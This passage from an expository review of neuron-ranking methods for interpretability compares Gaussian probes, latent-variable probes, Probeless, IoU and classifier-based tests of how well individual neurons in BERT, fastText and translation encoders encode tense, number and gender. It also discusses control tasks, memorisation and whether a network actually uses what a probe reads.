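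The Gaussian probe can also draw more complicated boundaries than a linear probe. Because each label has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between two labels can be a curve such as an ellipse or a parabola. This kind of classifier is called quadratic discriminant analysis.

### Greedy selection on a tense example

Suppose the means for present-tense verbs are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.15, the covariances are the same as for past-tense verbs, and both tenses are equally common. The table shows how well each group would do on many new verbs.

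| Group | Average log₂ probability of the correct tense | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.51 | 84% |
| Neuron 2 | −0.58 | 82% |
| Neuron 3 | −0.84 | 69% |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | −0.51 | 84% |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | −0.44 | 87% |

The search first selects neuron 1. In the second round, it compares the two pairs that contain neuron 1 and selects neuron 3, although neuron 2 scores much higher on its own. Neuron 2 adds nothing because neuron 1 already provides all of neuron 2's information about tense. A ranking by single-neuron scores would put neuron 2 second.

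Suppose the verb "supported" has activations of 0.1 in neuron 1 and −0.3 in neuron 3. Using neuron 1 alone, the probe gives the past tense a probability of 34%, so it gets the tense wrong. Adding neuron 3 raises the probability to 58%, which corrects the prediction.

Torroba Hennigen's team fitted the distributions on training data, selected neurons on a second set of words and measured the results on a third. They suspected that selecting neurons by performance would be more robust than selecting them by weights, as LCA does. Their experiments took 2 days and 19 hours in total on a computer with one graphics processor.

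### Accuracy and mutual information

The team measured accuracy but based their conclusions mainly on mutual information, which is the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the label:

MI = H(V) − H(V | activations)

H(V) is the entropy of the label, which measures the uncertainty before the activations are known. For two equally common tenses, it is 1 bit. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The team estimated it by averaging −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives the correct label over the test words. In the tense example, 0.51 bits remain with neuron 1, so the mutual information is 0.49 bits. With neurons 1 and 3, the mutual information rises to 0.56 bits. Dividing the mutual information by H(V) gives a normalised score, which is 1 if the activations determine the label completely.

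An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary, so this method estimates a lower bound on the true value. Adding a neuron to a group cannot lower the true value, but it can lower the estimate, because the probe may model the larger group badly. The team therefore reported, for each group, the highest estimate among the group and its subsets.

Their results for Latin show why they distrusted accuracy. Averaged over grammatical features, the probe labelled slightly more than 65% of Latin words correctly, but always choosing the most common label would have given 65%, and the mutual information was roughly zero. For example, if 65% of verbs are past tense and a probe gives every verb a 65% probability of past, its accuracy is 65%. The entropy of the label is 0.93 bits and the remaining uncertainty is also 0.93 bits, so the probe has found no information. Comparing accuracy with a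 baseline would reveal the same problem, but mutual information already accounts for the baseline.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can find, since a weaker one only underestimates how much information the activations contain.

This is a good argument if the question is whether the information is present. It is less helpful in a search for grammatical neurons, because mutual information doesn't depend on the form the information takes. Activations that identify the noun "autoridad" also determine its gender, even if the network has nothing like a gender neuron.

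### Results in 36 languages

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to 36 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. They compared word vectors from the final layer of multilingual BERT, which depend on the sentence, with those from fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers. Each probe covered one feature, such as tense, and only words that have that feature. This avoids the combined tags that made LCA's results on morphology hard to interpret. The team dropped labels with fewer than 100 different words, so the probe for Spanish tense, for example, distinguished only present and past.

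On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information that the probe could extract about a feature, compared with about 10 for fastText. With only two neurons, the average normalised mutual information was 0.306 for fastText and about half that for BERT. With 50 neurons, the gap shrank to 0.053. The team concluded that grammatical information is highly concentrated in fastText and more dispersed in BERT. However, the neuron counts are fairly close as shares of each model's vector, at 3.3% for fastText and 4.6% for BERT.

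English tense needs particularly few neurons. In a scatter plot of BERT's two most informative neurons for tense, past and present verbs form two largely separate clouds. The separation is clearer in fastText. The paper doesn't report an accuracy for these two neurons alone, so we can't compare them directly with the tense neurons in translation networks.

With 50 neurons, fastText also encoded most features better than BERT, except for gender, number and animacy (whether a noun refers to something living). This is surprising, since fastText vectors ignore context and can't distinguish the present "put" from the past "put". Such cases are apparently too rare to matter much, and a word's form usually identifies its tense. A high score for tense in this study therefore doesn't show that a neuron responds to context.

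Adding neurons beyond roughly 35 brought little improvement, but the team didn't define a precise cut-off. The other 733 neurons may also encode grammar, because a neuron that duplicates one the search has already selected brings no improvement, however much it encodes.

### Where the Gaussian probe fails

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, identify two assumptions behind the Gaussian probe's ranking, either of which can be wrong: that activations follow a normal distribution, and that a greedy search finds good groups of neurons.

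Torroba Hennigen's team found a pair of fastText neurons that are informative about number in Portuguese but don't follow a joint normal distribution. The Gaussian probe didn't select this pair, and the team found it only with a model that also allows for extreme values. A few extreme values can greatly increase a neuron's variance. The fitted curves then become wide and flat, and they overlap even if most activations separate the labels well. As Antverg and Belinkov point out, adding such a neuron is unlikely to improve the probe, so the search doesn't select it.

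This could matter for LSTM translation encoders, because a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit and so fits badly if many activations are close to −1 or 1.

The greedy search can fail even if every distribution is normal. Suppose the encoder in the tense example has two more neurons. Neuron 4 encodes tense weakly and the word's position strongly, and neuron 5 encodes only position. Alone, neuron 4 gives 62% accuracy and neuron 5 gives 50%. If their correlation within each tense is 0.98, the probe can use neuron 5 to remove the position signal from neuron 4, and together they give 93%. The search still selects neurons 1 and 3, which give 87%. It never tests neurons 4 and 5 as a pair because neither is selected in the first round.

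A third problem is the amount of data the probe needs. A full BERT probe has 296,064 parameters for each label, nearly all of them covariances. If a label has fewer words than the vector has neurons, the estimated covariance matrix shows no variation in some directions, and the formula can't be used. Torroba Hennigen's team prevented this by combining the data with a prior, which is an initial guess about the means and covariances.

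According to the paper's formulas, this prior also shrinks the variances. For a label with N words and a vector of 768 neurons, they shrink to about (N + 1)/(N + 1540) of their values in the data. For the English past tense, with 9,359 training words, the reduction is only 14%. For the Latin imperfective, with 138 words, the probe would use about one twelfth of the real variance. It would then be far too confident and would tend to assign unusual words to the more common label, whose variances have shrunk less. This may have contributed to the poor results for Latin, although BERT and fastText may also represent Latin badly.

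Dalvi's team studied encoders with 2,000 neurons, for which the same formulas would shrink the variances even more. A label with 1,000 words would keep only a fifth of its real variance. Anyone using this probe on a large translation encoder should therefore collect many examples of each label or choose a different prior.

### Training one probe on random groups

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, removed the assumption of normal distributions. Their probe is a linear classifier with a single set of weights that has to work for any group of neurons. Formally, it treats the group C as an unknown, or latent, variable and averages over all possible groups:

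P(v | h) = Σ_C P(v | C, h) P(C)

For BERT this sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so the team approximated it by sampling. At each training step they drew five random groups, set all neurons outside each group to zero and adjusted the weights to improve the predictions. Training also adjusted how likely each neuron was to be sampled. The more successful of two versions, conditional Poisson sampling, first chose the group's size at random and then its members.

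LCA's masking test also sets neurons to zero, but it uses a probe trained with every neuron present. Stańczak and colleagues describe such a probe as the special case of their own probe in which the sample always contains all the neurons.

They compared the probes on multilingual BERT across 29 combinations of language and grammatical feature. The table shows averages for random groups of neurons. "Latent" is the version with conditional Poisson sampling, "linear" is an ordinary linear probe with masking, and MI is normalised mutual information.

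| Neurons | MI, latent | MI, linear | MI, Gaussian | Accuracy, latent | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 | 66% | 51% | 69% |
| 50 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −1.20 | 73% | 59% | 80% |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.24 | −61.70 | 86% | 77% | 88% |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1067.08 | 93% | 95% | 87% |

The Gaussian probe has the highest accuracy in the first three rows and the lowest mutual information in the last three. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative estimates show that the probe gave the correct label a very low probability for some words. If that probability is 0.1%, the word adds about 10 bits of uncertainty. One such mistake in every ten words is enough to cancel all the information about a two-way distinction, while accuracy could still be 90%.

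A few very bad cases dominate these averages. For groups of 50 neurons, the latent-variable probe had higher mutual information than the Gaussian probe in only 58% of comparisons. When the team selected neurons greedily instead of at random, for small groups the Gaussian probe was about as good, and slightly better on average. So the latent-variable probe offers little advantage for finding a handful of tense neurons, but a large one for studying hundreds.

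The comparison also weakens one piece of evidence that grammar is concentrated in a few neurons. Torroba Hennigen's team had found that the Gaussian probe was hardly more accurate with the full BERT vector than with the 50 selected neurons. But in the later experiments, a linear probe labelled 95% of words correctly from the full vector, while the Gaussian probe labelled only 87% correctly. The Gaussian probe's limitations may therefore explain at least part of why its accuracy hardly improved with the full vector.

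Sharing one set of weights across all groups has a drawback too, because the probe recovers less information. On six of the features, Stańczak's team also trained a new probe for every group. With 50 random neurons, the new probes reached a normalised mutual information of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the latent-variable probe. The new probes were much slower, though, taking several hours for English number, while the faster probes took minutes or seconds.

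The latent-variable probe still relies on greedy selection. With it, the team found that gender is easier to predict in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. Scores for Russian and Polish also rose more slowly as neurons were added, which suggests that gender is more dispersed there. For number, the 30 most informative neurons overlapped significantly across Arabic, English, Polish, Portuguese and Russian, so a multilingual encoder may use some of the same neurons for number in several languages.

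### Ranking by differences of means

Antverg and Belinkov's method, Probeless, doesn't involve predictions at all. It computes the mean activation q(z) of each neuron for every label z and gives the neuron the score

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. With two labels, such as past and present, the score is the absolute difference between the two means. The neuron with the largest score comes first.

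Ranking by differences of means takes very little computation. For tense in a vector of 768 neurons, it requires 1,536 means and one sort. It needs no training and no choice of penalties or priors. It also scores each neuron separately, so correlations between neurons can't distort the scores.

However, the formula ignores how much activations vary within each label. Suppose neurons A and B have these values, where the spread is the standard deviation within each tense:

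| Neuron | Difference between the means | Spread | Accuracy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2.0 | 61% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 98% |

The accuracies assume normal distributions and equally common tenses. Probeless ranks A first because A's means are further apart, but A's activations for the two tenses overlap so much that it is only slightly better than guessing. B's activations hardly overlap. Dividing each difference in means by the spread gives 0.55 for A and 4 for B, which puts B first. You et al. included a ratio of this kind in their score for gender neurons in language models.

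A spread of 2.0 is impossible in an LSTM, but the same mistake can occur with smaller spreads. Ranking by difference of means would put a neuron with a difference of 0.3 and a spread of 0.5 above one with a difference of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05, although the first gives 62% accuracy and the second 98%.

Probeless also misses neurons whose activations differ between classes in spread but not in mean. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 for both tenses, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the past and 0.5 for the present. Its Probeless score is zero, but a Gaussian probe would label 82% of verbs correctly by treating activations near zero as past and all others as present.

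With three labels, the score depends only on the lowest and highest means. If a neuron's means are −0.2 for neuter, 0.1 for masculine and 0.5 for feminine, the differences between the three pairs add up to 1.4, twice the distance between the lowest and highest means. The total would be the same wherever the masculine mean fell between the other two. A neuron that distinguishes all three genders can therefore tie with one that distinguishes only the feminine from the rest.

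Scale also complicates a result about multilingual BERT. Antverg and Belinkov found that, in one of its middle layers, 70 of the top 100 Probeless neurons for number were the same in Spanish and French, while two random selections would share about 13. Some of the shared neurons may encode number in both languages, but random selection is too weak a comparison because neurons with large activations have an advantage in every Probeless ranking. If the same neurons have large activations in both languages, the rankings would overlap somewhat anyway.

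Despite these weaknesses, Probeless did well when Antverg and Belinkov used it to choose which neurons to alter to change a model's output. Differences of means are also still used on whole vectors. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) subtracts the mean vectors of two classes to get a direction, and uses it to test whether 25 language models represent the grammaticality of sentences.

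Fan's team use a variant of Probeless that compares a neuron's mean activation for one label with its mean for all other words. For the past tense, this would favour neurons that respond to verbs in general, since most of the other words aren't verbs. Their printed formula also omits the absolute value, so taken literally it would rank a neuron at the bottom if its activation is strongly negative on past-tense verbs.

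They also adapt a method from image classification, intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a neuron's high activations coincide with a label. If a neuron exceeds a chosen threshold on 100 words, and 60 of them are among the text's 80 past-tense verbs, then 120 words are in at least one of the two sets and the score is 60/120, or 0.5. This method would also miss a neuron that marks the past tense with negative activations, as neuron 1902 appeared to do in one of the Dalvi team's translation networks.

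### What each ranking rewards

The best ranking depends on its purpose. The Gaussian probe skips duplicate neurons, which suits predicting tense from as few neurons as possible, because duplicates add no information. Single-neuron scores and Probeless give identical neurons the same rank. This makes them better for erasing tense or changing it in a translation, because the decoder can still use any duplicates that are left unchanged.

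| Method | Ranks a neuron high if | Ignores or misses |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | it has a large weight in a linear probe that uses all neurons | differences in scale; signals that many similar neurons share |
| Single-neuron F1 | it predicts the label well on its own | information that several neurons carry only jointly |
| MaxCorr and MinCorr | it closely matches single neurons in other networks | grammatical labels; information that other networks spread over many neurons |
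| Regression across networks | the neurons of another network together predict it well | grammatical labels; differences in scale, unless the error is adjusted |
| SVCCA | not applicable, because it ranks directions | the roles of single neurons |
| Gaussian probe | it adds the most to the neurons already selected | duplicates; activations far from a normal distribution; pairs that are useful only together |
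| Latent-variable probe | it adds the most to the neurons already selected, using shared weights | duplicates; information that requires different weights for each group |
| IoU | its high activations coincide with the label | negative activations; differences on one side of the threshold |
| Probeless | its mean activation differs greatly between labels | spread within each label; information that several neurons carry only jointly |

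## Testing a ranking with a classifier

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a classifier on the top k neurons and treating its accuracy as a measure of the ranking's quality. They can't check the ranking directly because nobody knows which neurons in a network truly encode tense. Dalvi and colleagues used this test when they retrained a classifier on the top 10% of neurons in their translation networks. But high accuracy can be due to the classifier as well as the choice of neurons.

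Suppose a linear method and a Gaussian method each rank the neurons for tense. The table gives invented accuracies for both classifiers on the top 20 neurons from each ranking.

| Classifier | Linear method's ranking | Gaussian method's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84% | 80% |
| Gaussian | 91% | 88% |

Both classifiers do better with the linear method's ranking than with the Gaussian method's. But researchers usually test each ranking with the classifier that produced it, so they would compare 84% for the linear method with 88% for the Gaussian and prefer the Gaussian ranking, which scores higher only because its classifier is better.

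### Swapping classifiers and rankings

Antverg and Belinkov separated the two factors by testing every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They used seven rankings: one each from the linear probe's weights, the Gaussian probe and Probeless, the reverse of those three, and a random ranking. For the linear ranking, they averaged each neuron's absolute weights over all labels instead of merging separate lists as LCA does. Merging gives every label the same number of places near the top, even if one label needs ten neurons and another needs two.

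The experiments covered all 14 combinations on multilingual BERT, using up to 150 of its 768 neurons. They spanned nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 configurations, such as Spanish gender in layer 2. The accuracies fell into three patterns.

| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard | Every ranking beats random neurons, and random neurons beat every reversed ranking |
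| Gaussian ahead | Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier with a random or reversed ranking beats the linear classifier with its own ranking |
| Linear ahead | The linear classifier with a random or reversed ranking beats the Gaussian classifier with its own ranking |

Almost half of the configurations follow the standard pattern. In the others, the usual test can give absurd results, such as one method's reversed ranking, which starts with the neurons the method ranks as least informative, beating another method's best neurons. Where the linear classifier is ahead, the Gaussian classifier fits the activations badly, and its accuracy can fall as it receives more neurons. It sometimes does worse than always choosing the most common label. Antverg and Belinkov found very similar patterns in XLM-R, another multilingual Transformer.

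The rankings are still informative. Both classifiers did significantly better with the top neurons than with random ones, and significantly better with random ones than with the bottom neurons. The direction is clear, though the significance tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat because they treat layers 2, 7 and 12 of the same model as separate cases.

Rankings are easier to compare when the classifier stays the same. With small groups of neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. This is good evidence for the Gaussian ranking, since one would expect a linear classifier to do better with neurons ranked by its own weights. With larger groups, the linear classifier did better with its own ranking. Probeless usually did worse than both, but it was the only method without a matching classifier in the test.

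This test best supports the Gaussian ranking for finding a handful of tense neurons and the linear ranking for finding a hundred or more. The evidence comes from Transformer language models, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a translation encoder.

### Control tasks

A classifier can also score well by memorising words. If the activations identify the word "supported", the classifier can predict past tense because "supported" was past tense in the training data, even if no neuron encodes tense.

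Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can do this. They gave each word type (each distinct word form) a random label and kept that label for all its occurrences. For tense, a control task might look like this:

| Word type | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| supported | past | present |
| published | past | past |
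| recognizes | present | past |
| recalls | present | present |

The control label of "supported" is "present" in every sentence, in both training and test data. Neither a word's ending nor its context helps to predict its control label, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. It can only guess the label of a word type missing from its training data. If 90% of the test words belong to types in the training data and the two labels are equally common, the highest expected accuracy is 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%.

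Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels. Hewitt and Liang measured it for English part-of-speech tags, using the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
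| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also learns nearly all the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, so choosing a linear probe, as Dalvi's team did, only reduces the problem. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that researchers still disagree about whether probes should be simple, since a more complex probe may find information that a linear one misses.

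Selectivity can also show differences between networks that accuracy doesn't. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained network and 20.6 for the untrained one. Words were harder to identify in the trained network, so its probe had to get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity.

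In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one with every ranking once the number of neurons passed a certain point. One likely reason is that the Gaussian classifier fits more values, so it can more easily learn the peculiarities of individual words. With 50 neurons, it fits 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances per label, while the linear classifier fits about 50 weights.

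Memorisation also explains why the Gaussian classifier did better in most of the part-of-speech configurations. Pronouns and determiners are small, closed sets of very common words, so a classifier that remembers them gets many test words right. Antverg and Belinkov had already dropped labels with fewer than 100 word types, which removed most such words from the other attributes.

### Could memorise, or did memorise?

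A probe with low selectivity can memorise words, but it may not have done so on the real task. When a word's ending and context indicate the past tense, the probe may learn that general pattern instead.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe, which uses prompts to get part-of-speech tags from a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although another of the study's tests had suggested the opposite.

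*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures memorisation on the real labels. The researchers split the training sentences randomly in half and trained the probe on one half. They compared its test accuracy on words that occurred only in that half (seen words) with its accuracy on words that occurred only in the other half (unseen words). Because the split is random, the two groups should be equally difficult apart from the effect of training.

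The experiments used a Czech-English Transformer translator, so this evidence is directly relevant to translation encoders. The table gives accuracies for part-of-speech tags with the largest training set, 30,000 sentences.

| Activations | Probe | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before the encoder | linear | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Word vectors before the encoder | one hidden layer | 98.4% | 94.2% |
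| Encoder output | linear | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Encoder output | one hidden layer | 97.7% | 96.1% |

A linear probe on the encoder output showed no sign of memorisation. With only 50 training sentences, the gap was 3.3 points on the encoder output and 24.1 points on the word vectors before the encoder. This is reassuring for LCA, which uses a linear probe on encoder activations from thousands of sentences.

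But the method mostly tests uncommon words. A word that occurs in n training sentences has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being absent from the probe's half. That is about 3% for a word in five sentences and about 0.1% for a word in ten. The result therefore provides little evidence about common words, which a probe has the most opportunity to memorise. It also covers only parts of speech, and the result for gender may be very different.

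### Why gender is a special case

A gender task in Spanish resembles a control task because most nouns have one fixed gender, and often no general rule predicts it. A probe can therefore do well just by identifying each individual noun.

Bisazza and Tump showed that a probe can accurately predict a meaningless label. They randomly assigned one label to half of their French vocabulary and a second label to the rest, then trained probes on the word vectors from their translation networks. A linear probe predicted the labels with 86% accuracy and a non-linear one with 98%. Someone who didn't know that the labels were random might have concluded that the networks represent them.

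This also makes low selectivity hard to interpret for gender. A powerful probe may reach nearly the same high accuracy on real genders and randomly assigned ones, whether or not the encoder has neurons that respond to gender itself.

A probe can memorise tense and number too. "Supported" is normally past and "authorities" is always plural, so remembering each form gives the right answer for most words. But tense and number endings follow patterns that extend to new words, and agreement often provides further evidence. A probe that has learned from "supported" and "published" should be able to recognise "recommended" as past, whereas learning that "autoridad" is feminine doesn't help it with the gender of "árbol" (tree).

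It is fairer to test a probe on words it wasn't trained on. Bisazza and Tump trained their probes on 15,000 word types and tested them on another 15,000. Probes on word vectors from before the encoder predicted tense, number and gender no better than always guessing the most common label. Probes on the encoder's top layer did better on all three features, so that layer's information about unseen words came from context. Their accuracy for gender averaged 68% across the three target languages. This is lower than the accuracy a probe reached by memorising a meaningless label on known words, although the two figures come from different layers.

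If a probe trained on half the nouns can recognise the gender of the others, the encoder must represent gender in a similar way across nouns, as we would expect of a real gender neuron. If the probe fails, the neurons at the top of its ranking may just identify frequent nouns. In United Nations text, a neuron that responds to "parties", "authorities" and "measures" could rank high for feminine gender because these words appear so often. Neuron 269, the "gender detector" in an English-Spanish network, would be a good subject for this test. A researcher could select neurons using one set of nouns and score neuron 269 on another.

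Words with several possible labels, such as "put" and "doctor", are an even harder test, because a classifier can't always label them correctly by memorizing one label per word. Bisazza and Tump left out ambiguous words to make their comparison of layers fair, so their results don't show how well the encoders handle these words.

### How well random neurons do

Fan and colleagues show another weakness of the usual test. They trained linear classifiers to recognise one part of speech at a time in BERT. Each classifier used equal numbers of words with and without the tag, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracies averaged over all tags and layers. "Lasso" ranks neurons by the weights of linear probes with only an L1 penalty, and "Ridge" uses probes with only an L2 penalty.

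| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

With 100 neurons, about 13% of the layer, the classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.92 using a random selection and 0.98 using the best ranking. An accuracy of 0.95 is therefore weaker evidence for a ranking than it seems, because random neurons come within three points of it. The differences are clearer with fewer neurons, and error rates show them better than accuracies do. At 100 neurons, the classifier makes four times as many errors with random neurons as with the Ridge ranking.

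Fan's team take the high score from random neurons as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task. The score could also be high because BERT holds so much redundant information about parts of speech that any 100 neurons contain most of it. Earlier results from probes retrained on random or bottom-ranked neurons make this plausible. A control task with the same random neurons could help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

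The team also argue that the test favours rankings that come from classifiers. The Ridge results fit this claim, but the Lasso ranking also comes from a classifier, and it does no better than Probeless at 70 or 100 neurons.

### Does agreement show that a ranking is right?

Fan and colleagues distrust classifier accuracy, so they propose judging each ranking by its agreement with the others. They hypothesize that neurons found by several methods are more informative. The overlap between two methods is the number of neurons in both top lists, divided by the number in at least one of them. A method's AvgOverlap is its average overlap with all the other methods.

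Their other score, NeuronVote, also depends on the order of the neurons. It combines the other methods' lists into one, giving more points to neurons nearer the top of each list, and measures the tested method's overlap with the combined list. The example below uses invented lists of three neurons, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| Method | Top three neurons | Overlap with Probeless |
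|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 7, 3, 55 | |
| LCA | 7, 12, 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Lasso | 7, 3, 20 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Ridge | 12, 7, 41 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The AvgOverlap of Probeless is 0.4. In the combined list, neuron 7 gets 8 points, neuron 12 gets 5 and neuron 3 gets 3, so these are the top three. Probeless selects two of them, and its NeuronVote is 2/4, or 0.5. NeuronVote tends to be higher than AvgOverlap because the combined list leaves out neurons that only one method chose.

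These are the actual scores for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan's team also report that the best methods share over 60% of their top neurons. This is compatible with an average overlap of at most 0.269 because the higher figure applies only to particular pairs. LCA and Lasso overlap by up to 64%, and in one comparison Probeless overlaps with LCA by 66% and with Lasso by 55%. Ridge overlaps with any other method by at most 29%, and the Gaussian method has no substantial overlap with any other. Two close matches can't raise an average over five methods very far. If Probeless had overlaps of 0.66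 and 0.55 with two methods and none with the other three, its average would be 0.24. The averages also include the last layer, where LCA and Lasso agree less with the other methods.

So the claim that the methods share over 60% of their neurons isn't true of the methods in general. It is also partly circular, because the "best" methods are the ones that agree most.

Agreement well above the random level suggests that the methods are detecting something real, though it may not be the property the researcher has in mind. The methods all learn from the same labelled words, so if most plural nouns in the data end in "-s", every method could select a neuron that responds to "-s".

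Similar methods can also share errors. Fan's team stress that their three highest-scoring methods are diverse, but LCA only adds an L2 penalty to Lasso, and three of their six methods use the weights of a linear probe. They acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" that lowers the score of a method that ranks neurons differently, and they recommend comparing many diverse methods.

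Even Probeless and LCA may share an error, since the scale of a neuron's activations can bias both rankings. Fan's team tested a new method, MeanSelect, which reduces this bias by dividing the difference in means by the range of the neuron's activations. In the last layer, MeanSelect's NeuronVote is 0.402 in BERT and 0.328 in RoBERTa, compared with 0.515 and 0.580 for Probeless. Lower scores are what one would expect if some of the agreement came from the scale of the activations, but dividing by the range may also introduce errors.

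A ranking can also differ from the others for good reasons. The Gaussian ranking, for example, skips duplicate neurons. It has the lowest agreement of the six methods, yet Antverg and Belinkov found that its small groups of neurons worked better even in a linear classifier. In Fan's results, Ridge has the highest classifier accuracy but only moderate agreement. Low agreement is therefore poor evidence against a ranking, although agreement can support one when the methods have different weaknesses.

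### Controls for a study of grammatical neurons

A study that ranks neurons for tense, number or gender needs a baseline that suits its test words. For words that also occur in the training data, the baseline should assign each word its most common label, since a probe could memorize these labels. Dalvi's French morphology probe scored below this baseline. For new words, the baseline should assign the most common label overall.

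The study also needs random groups of the same size, tested with the same classifier. Several random groups are better than one, because a single group might happen to include an important neuron. Reversed rankings, a second type of classifier and selectivity provide further checks. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports selectivity for both the selected neurons and the full set. This is useful because a probe may identify words more or less easily from a selection than from the full set.

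Control labels can depend on position instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives random labels to positions in a language model's chain of reasoning, to measure how much a probe can learn from position alone. A similar control would suit translation encoders, because many of their neurons track a word's position in the sentence.

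The test set should include word types that the classifier never saw in training and that researchers didn't use to choose the neurons. Most unseen words in an ordinary test set are rare, so picking those out isn't enough. Splitting the vocabulary at random, as Bisazza and Tump did, keeps common words in both halves. However, *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* points out that the held-out words still occur in the training sentences, so the vectors of neighbouring words may contain information about them.

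Finally, researchers should repeat the training with different samples and report how much the results vary. Bisazza and Tump averaged their results over five vocabulary splits. The Czech-English study repeated each experiment ten times, and the linear probe's accuracy on unseen words had a standard deviation of 5.6 points with 50 training sentences and 0.4 points with 30,000. Dalvi's team found a gap of 3.9 points between the top and bottom neurons in its German network. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance with 50 training sentences, but the team used 20,000, so it is probably more than chance.

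## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Even if a classifier passes every control for memorisation, including selectivity, it shows only that certain neurons predict tense. The classifier isn't part of the translation network, so its accuracy doesn't depend on what the decoder does. A neuron can therefore encode tense perfectly without affecting the translation.

### A neuron with no outgoing weight

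Suppose neuron 1 of an encoder has an activation of 0.8 on past-tense verbs and −0.8 on present-tense verbs, and neuron 2 always copies it. A very simple decoder chooses between "apoyó" and "apoya" by computing the score

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

from the two activations, and gives the past form a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The table shows the probability of "apoyó" as the translation of "supported" for two choices of the decoder's weights.

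| Decoder weights w₁ and w₂ | Nothing changed | Neuron 1 set to zero | Neuron 2 set to zero | Both set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 92% | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| 3 and 3 | 99% | 92% | 92% | 50% |

If the decoder's weights are 3 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, the decoder doesn't use neuron 2, yet a probe can read tense from it without error. The two neurons have identical activations and differ only in their decoder weights, so no ranking based on activations and labels can distinguish them. Comparing independently trained networks doesn't help either, since any neuron that matches neuron 1 also matches neuron 2.

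Conversely, a neuron that the decoder needs can rank low. Because neurons 1 and 2 are duplicates, the Gaussian probe or a probe with only an L1 penalty may rank neuron 2 first and neuron 1 far down. A researcher who then erased only neuron 2 would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the decoder doesn't use tense.

Erasing every neuron in turn can still miss neurons that the decoder uses. When both neurons have a weight of 3, the decoder relies on them equally, but it still strongly favors the past tense after losing either one, so only erasing both shows that they matter.

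An outgoing weight of exactly zero is unlikely in a trained network, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In a recurrent encoder, a neuron might also help compute the next word's state but have little effect on the decoder. Bau's team would miss this role in their erasure experiments, because they changed neurons only after the encoder had finished.

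In the example, a linear probe can read neuron 2 as easily as neuron 1, so its success doesn't guarantee that the network uses the feature it reads. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common belief that linear probes do reveal features the network uses, while more complex probes risk finding features it doesn't.

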